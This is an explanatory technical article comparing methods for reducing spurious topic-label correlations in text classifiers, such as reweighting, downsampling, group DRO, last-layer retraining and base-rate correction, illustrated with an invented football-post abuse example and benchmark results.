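Weights matter while a classifier still makes errors on its training data. A small model can't fit all 1,000 football posts, so giving some posts more weight changes which ones it gets wrong. A large network can fit every training post, including the exceptions, and then there are no training errors for the weights to change.

The formula for log loss shows how the weights lose their influence during training. When the classifier gives a post's correct label a high probability, the loss is roughly e^(−m), where the margin m is the log-odds of that label. A weight of 9 makes the loss 9e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 2.2)), which has the same effect as subtracting 2.2 from the margin. Early in training, when margins are around 1 or 2, that is a large change. But a network that already fits every post can keep lowering its loss by enlarging all the margins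 together. Once they reach 50 or 100, a difference of 2.2 barely moves the boundary between the labels.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, and gave less weight to errors on one label or the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the proportion of test pairs that BERT judged equivalent. With the more extreme weights, this proportion took over 100 passes through the data to settle, and by then it showed no clear relation to the weights.

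They found the same with pictures of cats and dogs. On average, 82% of 17 models with different weights agreed on a picture, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement among the weighted models, because each model's answer was a majority vote of nine networks, and voting removes some of the disagreement. Still, changing the weights evidently had little effect on the models' answers.

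A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the weights' effect, presumably because it stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on the penalty because it makes the strength of the correction depend on a setting with no obvious connection to the weights. Discarding examples, by contrast, clearly changed the predictions. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of why the weights' effect fades.

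How much this matters for a text classifier depends on how long the developer trains it. Developers typically train BERT for three or four passes over the data, and at that point the example weights still have plenty of effect.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that making a network larger can increase its worst-group error even when the training data is reweighted. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, and weighted each group inversely to its size. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest networks made no errors on the training data and had a lower average error than the smallest on new photographs, but their worst-group error on those photographs exceeded 60%.

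Their explanation is that a network with room to memorize tends towards whichever solution requires the least memorizing. In the invented set, a network that relies on the topic has to memorize 200 exceptions, while one that relies on the other evidence, which is right 84% of the time, has to memorize about 320. Relying on the topic therefore requires less memorizing, and reweighting doesn't change either count. After downsampling to 400 posts, the topic is wrong on 200 and the other evidence on only about 64, so relying on the other evidence requires less.

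Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model, but only for data in which at most one example in about 2,000 is an exception. Their simulations are closer to the football case, with 3,000 examples, 90% of which followed the misleading pattern. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

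Downsampling worked as the explanation predicts. On the celebrity photographs, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small reweighted network, trained on all the data, had a similar average error of 11.3% but a worst-group error of 25.6%.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a different theoretical reason for discarding data. It studies classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each label, so the boundary depends on the most extreme examples. If extreme examples are fairly common, a group of 900 will usually contain more of them than a group of 100, and they push the boundary into the region where the smaller group's examples fall. Making the groups equal in size removes this imbalance.

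### Results on text

On text, downsampling and reweighting performed about equally well, although the experiments on photographs suggest that downsampling should beat the alternatives. Idrissi and colleagues trained BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI, grouping examples by label and by whether they mentioned an identity or contained negation words. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times.

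| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Upsampling to equal groups | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Downsampling to equal groups | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% | 78.0% |

The standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.7 to 2.0 points, so upsampling and downsampling are indistinguishable on both datasets, even though downsampling used only 19% of the CivilComments data and 4% of MultiNLI.

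About 4.5 of the nearly 11 points gained on CivilComments come from breaking the link between identity and toxicity, since upsampling toxic comments alone had already reached 67.5%. That link is fairly mild, since 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. The invented football posts are much more skewed, so balancing should help more there.

Balancing achieved little on MultiNLI. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a classifier can't classify most pairs by relying on them and has to learn other evidence anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that in such cases the benefit of removing a mild correlation doesn't make up for the loss of data.

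Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) is a gentler method that trains on all the data and continually shifts weight towards the groups with the highest current loss, so a group stops receiving extra weight once the classifier handles it well. It scored more than 8 points above the next-best method on MultiNLI, but slightly below the two simpler methods on the other text dataset.

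Downsampling has practical advantages even where accuracy is equal. Removing the safeguards against overfitting (early stopping and strong regularization) lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points with downsampling and by 12 points with upsampling, averaged over these two datasets and two image datasets. A pass through the data typically took 5 minutes with downsampling instead of 33, so a developer can test more settings for the same money. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying downsampling first.

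Both methods need a validation set with topic labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the latter fell by 10.4 points with downsampling and 17.2 with upsampling. These losses were larger than the average gain from balancing. A developer who balances the football posts but then picks the model with the best overall score may end up with roughly the same worst-group accuracy as before.

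### Accuracy that collapses late in training

LaBonte and colleagues trained BERT on CivilComments for 20 passes without stopping early. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training with both upsampling and reweighting, and ended no higher than without any balancing. They balanced the labels across the whole dataset and not within groups, so their results concern class imbalance more directly than topic-label skew, but repeating a few examples too often carries the same danger in both cases.

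They attribute the collapse to overfitting. Toxic comments are about an eighth as common as non-toxic ones in this dataset, so upsampling shows the network each toxic comment about eight times as often. The network eventually memorizes these comments, especially those in the smaller of the two toxic groups. Idrissi and colleagues saw a milder form of the same tendency. Worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined under upsampling and group DRO, but stayed stable under downsampling.

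This also helps to explain why stopping early works so well. If one pass draws 1,000 football posts with replacement, half of them abusive, it will include only about 384 different abusive posts, and each acceptable post about five times. Upsampling is therefore partly downsampling for the first few passes. Idrissi and colleagues calculate that in one of the best runs on the celebrity photographs, the network had been trained on only 44% of the majority examples when training stopped.

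The remedy that LaBonte and colleagues propose is a mixture. The developer first discards majority examples at random until the imbalance is milder, say 3 to 1, and then upsamples the minority to close the rest of the gap. The invented football posts show the compromise:

| Method | Abusive posts kept | Times each acceptable post appears per appearance of an abusive one | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
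| Downsampling | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| Mixture at 3 to 1 | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| Upsampling | 900 | 9 | 360 |

The mixture recovers most of the effective sample that downsampling loses, and it repeats each acceptable post only a third as often as upsampling does. On CivilComments, a 3 to 1 mixture reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, higher than any of the three standard methods in the same experiments. A 2 to 1 mixture was also best on the bird photographs, but plain downsampling was best on the celebrity photographs, so the ratio has to be chosen using a validation set. Sampling from the full dataset at 2 to 1 worked less well than the mixture because it leaves part of the imbalance in place.

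LaBonte and colleagues also qualify the finding that larger networks do worse. They started from pretrained models, including five sizes of BERT from 4 million to 109 million parameters, and found that larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy when the labels were suitably balanced. Without suitable balancing, larger models did no better or did worse, and the harm was greatest on CivilComments. Even the largest BERT never fitted the MultiNLI training data perfectly, which may be why it didn't do worse than smaller models, as the large photograph classifiers did.

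The most direct recent test on text supports simple balancing. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* compared methods by training on two sources with different label shares and testing with those shares reversed. Here are the results for hate speech, for mentions of drug use in clinical notes, and for predicting the deaths of hospital patients from their notes:

| Training method | Hate speech | Drug use | Mortality |
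|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 83% | 37% |
| Upsampling | 58% | 87% | 47% |
| Downsampling | 61% | 87% | 47% |

These are worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations of 2 to 6 points. Over the three datasets, upsampling averaged 64% and downsampling 65%, while fifteen more elaborate methods averaged between 56% and 62%. The best of the fifteen, at 62%, also uses balanced sampling. Group DRO did no better than ordinary training, although it did succeed on MultiNLI. If its groups were whole sources, it could not treat a source's exceptions differently from its typical texts.

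The simple methods still left a lot of error. A hate speech classifier with 61% accuracy in its worst group is better than one with 51%, but it is still too inaccurate to rely on.

### A separate weight for every post

Group weights treat all 100 acceptable football posts alike, although some of them are surely more informative than others. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, learn a weight for each example instead. They start with a network trained in the ordinary way, a pool of examples with no group labels, and a small target set that does have them. For each example i in the pool, they estimate how a slight increase in its weight would change the loss on the target set:

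influence of i = −∇L_targetᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The gradients ∇L_target and ∇ℓᵢ measure how the target loss and the example's loss respond to small changes in the classifier's parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move. If the influence is negative, giving the example more weight lowers the target loss, so the procedure raises its weight. It then retrains the classifier and repeats the calculation, concentrating on the groups with the most errors.

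Qiao and colleagues retrain only the network's last layer, which keeps the computation manageable and limits the network's capacity to memorize. Without that limit, the effect of the weights might fade, as Byrd and Lipton described. Across image and text tasks, worst-group accuracy averaged 1.0 point higher than with the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels. That is a small gain for the added complexity, at least for a developer who already knows the topic of every post.

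Many other methods give more weight to examples with high loss, on the theory that these are the exceptions the classifier needs to learn. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that mislabelled examples have high losses too. Such methods therefore also give extra weight to labelling errors, which does the most damage when the errors are concentrated in the minority groups.

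Ordinary group weights have a similar problem. Suppose the labellers mark 2% of the 900 abusive football posts as acceptable. The acceptable group then has 118 posts, of which 18 (15%) are mislabelled. Balancing gives each of those 18 posts about 7.5 times the weight of a correctly labelled abusive post. Before balancing a topic, it makes sense to have someone reread its minority-label posts, since there are few of them.

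Jo and colleagues weight examples without using the loss. From a small, correctly labelled validation set, they build a reference collection with the mix of groups they want. They then match the training data to that collection so that the total distance between matched examples is as small as possible. The distance between two examples is how differently a pretrained network represents them, and only examples with the same label can be matched. Each training example gets a score fᵢ, which is high if the example increases the total distance. Its weight is proportional to e^(−fᵢ/τ), where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on fewer examples. Mislabelled posts tend to lie far from the correctly labelled posts in the reference collection, so they receive little weight. The method had the best worst-group accuracy among those compared, both on standard benchmarks and with deliberately corrupted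 labels. It requires one ordinary training run, but a developer would still need clean labels and topics for the validation set.

### The price in average accuracy

On data with the same skew as the training set, balancing usually lowers average accuracy (from 93% to 84% in the invented example) and raises worst-group accuracy (from 46% to 84%). *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves, for a class of regression models, that relying on a misleading feature can reduce the error on such data.

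*Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports both figures for a method that infers the minority groups, adjusts the network's internal features and retrains the classifier on a balanced sample:

| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Ordinary | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| CivilComments | Balanced | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 82.1% | 68.1% |
| MultiNLI | Balanced | 80.4% | 73.1% |

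Some of the improvement probably comes from the adjusted features, so these figures don't isolate the effect of balancing, but they show how large the trade-off can be. On CivilComments, accuracy rose by 22 points for the worst group and fell by 5 points on average. On a site with a million comments a day, that fall would mean about 50,000 more errors daily. The resulting average of 87.2% is slightly below the 89% a classifier would score by flagging nothing, though average accuracy means little when one label is this rare.

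Rebalancing can also improve worst-group accuracy with little loss on the majority groups. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), rebalancing a classifier of bird photographs raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one to two points. This was a single run on one dataset. The program that picked out the minority examples flagged about twice as many as there were, but this did little harm, since giving extra weight to a few majority examples has little effect. This is modest evidence that rebalancing can tolerate some errors in topic labels.

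On CivilComments, a developer who only wants to break the link between topic and label can avoid some of the drawbacks of equal groups. Making every group equal raises the share of toxic comments from 11% to 50%, far more than breaking the link requires. The developer could instead weight comments so that 11% are toxic whether or not they mention an identity. This would leave an effective sample size of about 98% of the original, whereas downsampling to equal groups keeps only 19% of comments. It would not correct for the general rarity of toxic comments, so the classifier would still miss many of them, and worst-group accuracy would probably rise less. This weighting has no such advantage in the invented set, where the overall rate is already 50%.

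### Does balancing remove something useful?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to balancing datasets to remove correlations. They argue that too little balancing leaves misleading patterns in the data and too much leaves nothing to learn.

Their example of too little balancing is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorize the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will misclassify "not very good".

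The same thing can happen inside a balanced topic. Suppose 500 of 1,000 football posts are about referees, and 490 of those are abusive, compared with 410 of the other 500. After the developer downsamples football to 100 posts with each label, about 54 abusive and 10 acceptable posts about referees remain. The labels are now balanced across football posts, but about 84% of the posts about referees are still abusive, so the classifier can learn to flag any mention of a referee.

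Balancing every combination of words would solve that problem, but if every combination up to the length of the longest text were equally common with both labels, the texts would contain no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone can find a level of balancing that removes all the misleading patterns and leaves enough useful ones.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing all such correlations is desirable. Writers leave most of the context unsaid, so readers need sensible defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. Relying on this default will sometimes make a model wrong, but without it the model has no basis for a prediction when the text doesn't mention how the person felt. They would rather give models more context, let them abstain or ask when it is insufficient, and rely less on training with large labelled datasets.

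The argument is strong against removing every correlation, but a developer who balances the labels within football is trying to remove only one. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some misleading correlations and improve performance on new data. The gains on hate speech and clinical notes in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* came from removing a single correlation. Balancing football also leaves most defaults alone, because the classifier loses only the presumption that a football post is abusive. It can still learn that "shoot" is usually harmless in a match report, since that depends on how words are used within the topic.

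If a random sample from the platform confirms that presumption, it is a useful default of the kind Schwartz and Stanovsky defend, and balancing it away makes the classifier worse. Otherwise, removing it improves the classifier.

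## What can be done without topic labels, or after training?

Balancing requires a topic label for every training post and a new training run. A developer whose classifier is already in use may want a quicker remedy, and one with half a million posts not yet sorted by topic may want a remedy that needs fewer labels. The quickest remedy is to correct the classifier's scores without retraining it.

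### Swapping one base rate for another

The log-odds for a football post include the base rate of the training data as a separate term. A developer who knows the base rate in use can subtract the old term and add the right one:

corrected log-odds = original log-odds − ln [π_train/(1 − π_train)] + ln [π_use/(1 − π_use)]

Here π_train and π_use are the shares of the topic's posts that are abusive in the training data and in use. If 90% of football posts were abusive in training but only 5% are abusive on the platform, the correction is −2.2 − 2.9, or about −5.1. A score of 0.9 drops to 0.05, and a score of 0.99 drops to 0.37. With a threshold of 0.5, the system now flags only posts that originally scored above 0.994. In the invented example, this raises accuracy on football posts from 49% to 96% without retraining, but the classifier then misses 68% of the abuse.

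Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use Bayes' rule to derive the version for any number of labels. It multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of the label's new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The football correction applies only to football posts, so the system has to know what each incoming post is about. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, solve this by training a classifier to predict the topic and the label together. In the invented example it would give each post four probabilities, one per group, and the correction becomes

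P_use(label, topic | text) ∝ P_train(label, topic | text) × P_use(label, topic) / P_train(label, topic)

The probability of abuse is the sum of the probabilities of the two abusive groups. A post about the lawn at a football ground would get a mixture of the two topics' corrections. The developer needs topic labels for training, but not for later posts.

### Restoring calibration after downsampling

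The same formula repairs the scores of a classifier trained on balanced posts. If 90% of the platform's football posts really are abusive, a classifier trained on 100 posts with each label gives scores that are too low, and adding 2.2 to the log-odds corrects them. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) quotes an equivalent formula by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues for the probability of the label whose examples the developer kept in full:

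p = βγ / (1 − γ + βγ)

Here γ is the classifier's score for that label and β is the share of the other label's examples that the developer kept. If the developer kept 100 of the 900 abusive posts, β is 1/9, and a score of 0.5 for "acceptable" becomes 0.1.

With an ideal classifier, downsampling and then correcting the predictions would give the same result as training on the original data. Sun and colleagues argue that a real network trained on skewed data may rely on the topic as a shortcut and neglect the other evidence, and that no later correction can supply evidence the network never learned to use. They therefore train towards a balanced mix and restore the base rate afterwards. This also lets a developer update the base rate whenever the platform changes.

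The formula is exact only if the balanced classifier's own scores are accurate, which is less likely after discarding most of the data. The alternative is to hold back some labelled posts and fit a curve that maps scores to observed frequencies. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies for decision-tree models on five datasets, none of them text. Downsampling raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.19 on average, and from 0.01 to 0.40 on a dataset where one label was 70 times as common as the other.

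Liu attributes the extreme case mainly to the training set having only about 50 examples. But the control experiment used equally few examples with balanced labels, so it can't separate the effect of the small sample from that of the shifted base rate. A model that learned only an even base rate would have a gap of about 0.49 on that dataset.

Liu tested fitted curves on models trained with SMOTE, which creates artificial minority examples by interpolating between real ones. A curve reduced the models' gap from 0.061 to 0.021 with almost no loss of AUC. The formula fails after SMOTE because the artificial examples change what minority examples look like, as well as how common they are.

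A developer whose topics have skewed labels should fit a separate calibration curve for each topic. In the invented data set, the balanced classifier's scores are too low for football and too high for gardening. These errors cancel out when the two topics are pooled, so a single curve would not correct them.

### What the correction takes for granted

The correction assumes that texts with a given topic and label look the same in training and in use, and that only their proportions differ. Random downsampling guarantees this, because chance decides which abusive football posts stay. Saerens and colleagues point out that the assumption requires choosing training examples by label alone, not by content. Keyword searches select texts by content, so the assumption is least safe for datasets collected that way, which are also the most likely to need correcting.

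Suppose the acceptable football posts on the platform are more heated than those in the training set, so their evidence scores average 0 instead of −1. The developer applies the correction with the true base rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 posts, the classifier still catches only 16 of the 50 abusive ones, but it now wrongly flags 67 acceptable ones instead of 6, so about four out of five flags are false.

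Misjudging the base rate usually does less harm. If 20% of the football posts are abusive and the developer assumes 5%, accuracy is 86%, compared with 89% for the right correction and 56% for none. Although accuracy is only slightly lower than with the right correction, the errors are mostly missed abuse. The classifier misses 68% of the abusive posts instead of 38%.

The correction can also expose existing errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that an error in the log-odds stays the same size when the base rate changes, while the error in the probability can grow or shrink. Two football posts that score 0.990 and 0.994 before the correction score 0.37 and 0.49 after it. Neural networks are often badly calibrated near 0 and 1, so a log-odds correction as large as −5.1 relies on scores in the range where they are least reliable.

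A developer can try to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled posts. Saerens and colleagues start with the training base rate, correct every post's probability, take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. This is known as the EM algorithm. Using artificial data, they trained a network on evenly split labels and tested it on data where one label's share had fallen to 10%. The procedure estimated that share at 14.7%. Correcting with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got by using the true share. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a method that updates the estimate one text at a time. Both methods assume that the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

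The procedure does not correct for a change in wording. With the heated but harmless football posts from the example above, it would estimate that slightly more than half of football posts were abusive, when the true figure is 5%. Estimating the rate from a few hundred randomly sampled and labelled posts is much safer.

The results on text are also unimpressive so far. Sun and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to topics and labels jointly. On bird photographs, where the mix of groups changed a lot between training and test, average accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.2%. On CivilComments, it fell from 88.0% with ordinary training to 85.0%. The most common group in CivilComments was even more common in the test data than in the training data, which favoured a classifier specialized in that group.

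### A separate threshold for each topic

Per-topic thresholds can replace the correction. For example, raising the football threshold from 0.5 to 0.994 has exactly the same effect. They suit a developer who wants to set an error rate instead of matching a base rate. If a platform is willing to flag 5% of acceptable posts on any topic, the invented classifier needs a threshold of 0.97 for football and 0.29 for gardening, and it misses 36% of the abuse in both. If the platform is willing to flag only 1% of acceptable posts, the classifier misses 63% of the abuse.

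Separate thresholds correct the comparison between topics, because an acceptable football post no longer outranks an abusive gardening post just for being about football. They don't change the order of posts within a topic, so the AUC among football posts stays at 0.92 wherever the threshold is set. Reducing both kinds of error at once within a topic requires better evidence, because raising the threshold to let more harmless match reports through also lets through abusive posts with similar scores.

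Methods that retrain the classifier can also move errors between groups instead of removing them. On CivilComments, one method that Ravuru and Srivastava tried reduced their measure of the spread in accuracy between the 16 groups from 14.2 with ordinary training to 9.3. But the mean accuracy over those groups was 77.7% with ordinary training and 77.6% with this method, so losses in some groups cancelled out the gains in others.

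When the topic is a group of people, separate thresholds can make the same insult count as abuse in a comment about one religion but not in a comment about another. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some applications restrict or forbid this use of group membership, regardless of its effect on accuracy.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural classifier turns each text into several hundred numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into a score:

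log-odds = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Some features may respond to football vocabulary and others to insults. The last layer's weights w determine how much each feature counts, so the error may come mostly from those weights. If so, the developer can freeze the rest of the network and replace the last layer with one fitted on a small set in which every group is the same size. Football is uncorrelated with the label in that set, so the football features lose their influence while the insult features keep theirs. Unlike a new threshold, the new weights can also change the ranking of posts within a topic.

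Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They expected it to work because a network they trained on bird photographs had learned to recognize the birds but gave the background more weight. In the training photographs, the background always matched the type of bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on photographs with mixed backgrounds and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

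Training BERT on CivilComments in the ordinary way and then refitting its last layer on balanced subsets of the validation data raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose by almost 9 points and average accuracy fell by less than one. The last layer is a logistic regression, so fitting it takes minutes even on large datasets.

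The method can't recover evidence that the network never represented. Kirichenko and colleagues found this with composite images in which an easy cue predicted the label perfectly and the real evidence was much harder to learn. When the training data included a few exceptions to the cue, they could recover the real evidence well. The method might therefore fail on a football set with no acceptable posts, but 100 such posts would probably be enough for it to work. A network can also represent useful evidence in its earlier layers and discard it before the last. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted the new classifier on selected features from all the layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

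Later work reported that retraining the last layer seemed to help even on held-out data with the same skew as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (December 2025) tried to explain why. Its first hypothesis was that training pulls the features of all examples with the same label towards a single point, determined mostly by the majority groups, but does not do this to held-out examples. The measurements did not support this hypothesis, because the features had not collapsed in this way even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

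The explanation that held up is simpler, that retraining the last layer helps when the held-out set is better balanced than the training set. The study varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 1 in 20 to equality, separately for the full training run and for the last layer, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining the last layer produced significant gains only when the held-out set was the better balanced of the two, and it did harm when the balance was worse. On CivilComments, it gave almost the same result as training the whole network at the held-out set's ratio. Some of the earlier gains had come from held-out data that happened to be better balanced, and others from comparison with a network that upsampling had already damaged.

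So the method is just an easier way of balancing the data. Its advantage is that only the small set needs topic labels. The posts in that set should be new to the network, since Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they reused training data. The developer has only 100 acceptable football posts, and would have to hold some back from training or find more.

### Training on whichever group is worst

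Group DRO, the method that did so well on MultiNLI, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimize over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave a practical algorithm for it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each group has a weight q_g. When the algorithm draws examples from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a small step size, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and updates the classifier in proportion to q_g. If acceptable football posts have a loss of 1.5, abusive ones have a loss of 0.2 and η is 0.1, ten such updates make the first weight 3.7 times as large relative to the second.

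Fixed group weights can't adapt during training as those in group DRO do. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every MultiNLI group equally often, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training. The classifier had concentrated on the rarest group and done worse on the others. Group DRO reached 77.7%.

Like reweighting, group DRO loses its effect once the network fits its training data perfectly. At that point, its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. Stopping training early fixed this. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. This gives small groups more weight in training. On the bird photographs, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

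Group DRO needs the most labels of any method here, because every training example must have both a topic label and a class label. The trained classifier doesn't need a post's topic.

### Inferring the groups from a first model's mistakes

If nobody has recorded the topics, the classifier's mistakes can help identify which posts are exceptions. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a first model briefly, list the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second model from scratch with each listed example repeated several times.

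The skewed classifier would get about 140 of the 2,000 invented posts wrong. About 108 of these carry their topic's minority label, although only a tenth of all the posts do. Counting each misclassified post ten times would raise the minority-label posts' share of the total weight from 10% to 36%, which is a rough form of balancing that needs no topic labels.

Liu and colleagues found evidence that the second model benefits from the mix of groups on the list rather than the particular examples. When they swapped each listed bird photograph for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. However, the method depends on how long the first model trains. If it trains for too long, it memorizes the exceptions and the list is nearly empty, a failure that *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out.

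*Let Samples Speak* compares the methods on CivilComments, taking most of the figures from earlier papers:

| Method | Topic labels used | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 70.1% | 87.2% |

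On CivilComments, Just Train Twice comes within a point of the other methods on the worst group and loses the least average accuracy. But CivilComments is an easy test. Liu and colleagues themselves say that simply balancing the labels does about as well there as group DRO, so much of the gain may be unrelated to the link between identity and toxicity. On MultiNLI, where the labels are already balanced, Just Train Twice reached 72.6% on the worst group and group DRO reached 77.7%.

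How the groups are defined matters as much as the method. On CivilComments, Sun and colleagues measured 68.2% for ordinary training and 79.7% for group DRO. These figures are about ten points above those in the table because they tested on comments that mention any identity instead of testing on each identity separately. A new method's ten-point lead therefore means little unless the compared results are known to use the same groups. *Let Samples Speak* reports a lead of this size for its own method, which scored 79.5%.

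A list of mistakes also includes labelling errors, which weighting by loss picks up too. If 2% of the labels in the invented set were wrong, the list would contain about 175 posts, about 37 of them (21%) mislabelled. On the real CivilComments data, the list included 97% of the worst group, but that group made up only 8% of the list. Liu and colleagues didn't count how many of the other comments on the list were mislabelled.

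"Without topic labels" is also a slight exaggeration. *Let Samples Speak* marks Just Train Twice as needing no such labels, but Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the bird photographs and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the celebrity photographs. Both results are worse than those they report for ordinary training.

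The validation set can be small. In the bird experiment, 119 labelled photographs worked as well as the full set of about 1,200, but half that number did not. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with such labels should use them for training as well as tuning, as last-layer retraining does. Both uses require someone to suspect that football is the problem before they can label the validation posts by topic.

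## How much does adding the missing examples help?

A developer who balances a skewed dataset or corrects the classifier's scores still has the same 100 acceptable football posts. The developer could instead find or write more. Adding 800 acceptable football posts and 800 abusive gardening posts would bring all four groups in the invented set to 900 posts without discarding any.

New posts help more when they are added to a small group. With equal weights for the two labels, adding 100 acceptable football posts would raise the effective sample size from 360 to 655, while adding even thousands of abusive ones would leave it below 400.

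Weighting corrects only the topic's base rate, but new posts also give the classifier examples of how people talk about football when they mean no harm. How much it learns from them depends on where they come from.

### Harmless passages from Wikipedia

Dixon and colleagues tried adding the missing examples for the toxicity classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high score. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, so if the training set had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, roughly 58% of the training comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The same calculation gives 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual" and 9% for "atheist".

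They took new examples from Wikipedia articles, assuming that article text is not toxic. To check, they labelled 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were non-toxic. For each of the most skewed terms, they added enough passages to bring the share of toxic texts among those containing the term down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. If all the new passages had been long, the network could have kept treating short comments containing "gay" as toxic.

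In total they added 4,620 passages to 127,820 comments. By the figures above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200. For comparison, they trained a control version with 4,620 random article passages instead. They trained each version ten times:

| | Original data | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
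| Spread of false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Spread of false negative rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| Spread of pinned AUC | 6.4 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Adding the chosen passages cut the spread of false positive rates by 29% and the spread of false negative rates by 16%, where each spread is an equality difference summed over the identity terms. Results on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding random passages reduced neither spread, so the improvement came from what the chosen passages were about.

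This is good evidence that a small, targeted addition helps, but most of the spread remained. Dixon and colleagues measured the spreads only on template sentences, and the same research group later found more bias on real comments. They also didn't try giving more weight to their existing harmless comments, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the new text itself and how much from the change in base rate.

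### Reviews written by a language model

Wikipedia has plenty of harmless text about gay people, but it has no angry restaurant reviews. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT write the missing texts. To measure the results, they defined a score called Bias@C. For each label y, let

Δ_y = accuracy on texts with label y that mention the concept − accuracy on texts with label y that don't

With two labels, where 1 is positive and 0 is negative, Bias@C is Δ₁ − Δ₀. With five labels, it is the average of the differences over all pairs of labels. A score above zero means that mentioning the concept pushes the classifier towards the positive label. If football is the concept and "abusive" is label 1, the invented classifier scores 104 points. It is 52 points more accurate on abusive football posts than on abusive gardening posts (Δ₁ = 52), and 52 points less accurate on acceptable football posts than on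 acceptable gardening posts (Δ₀ = −52).
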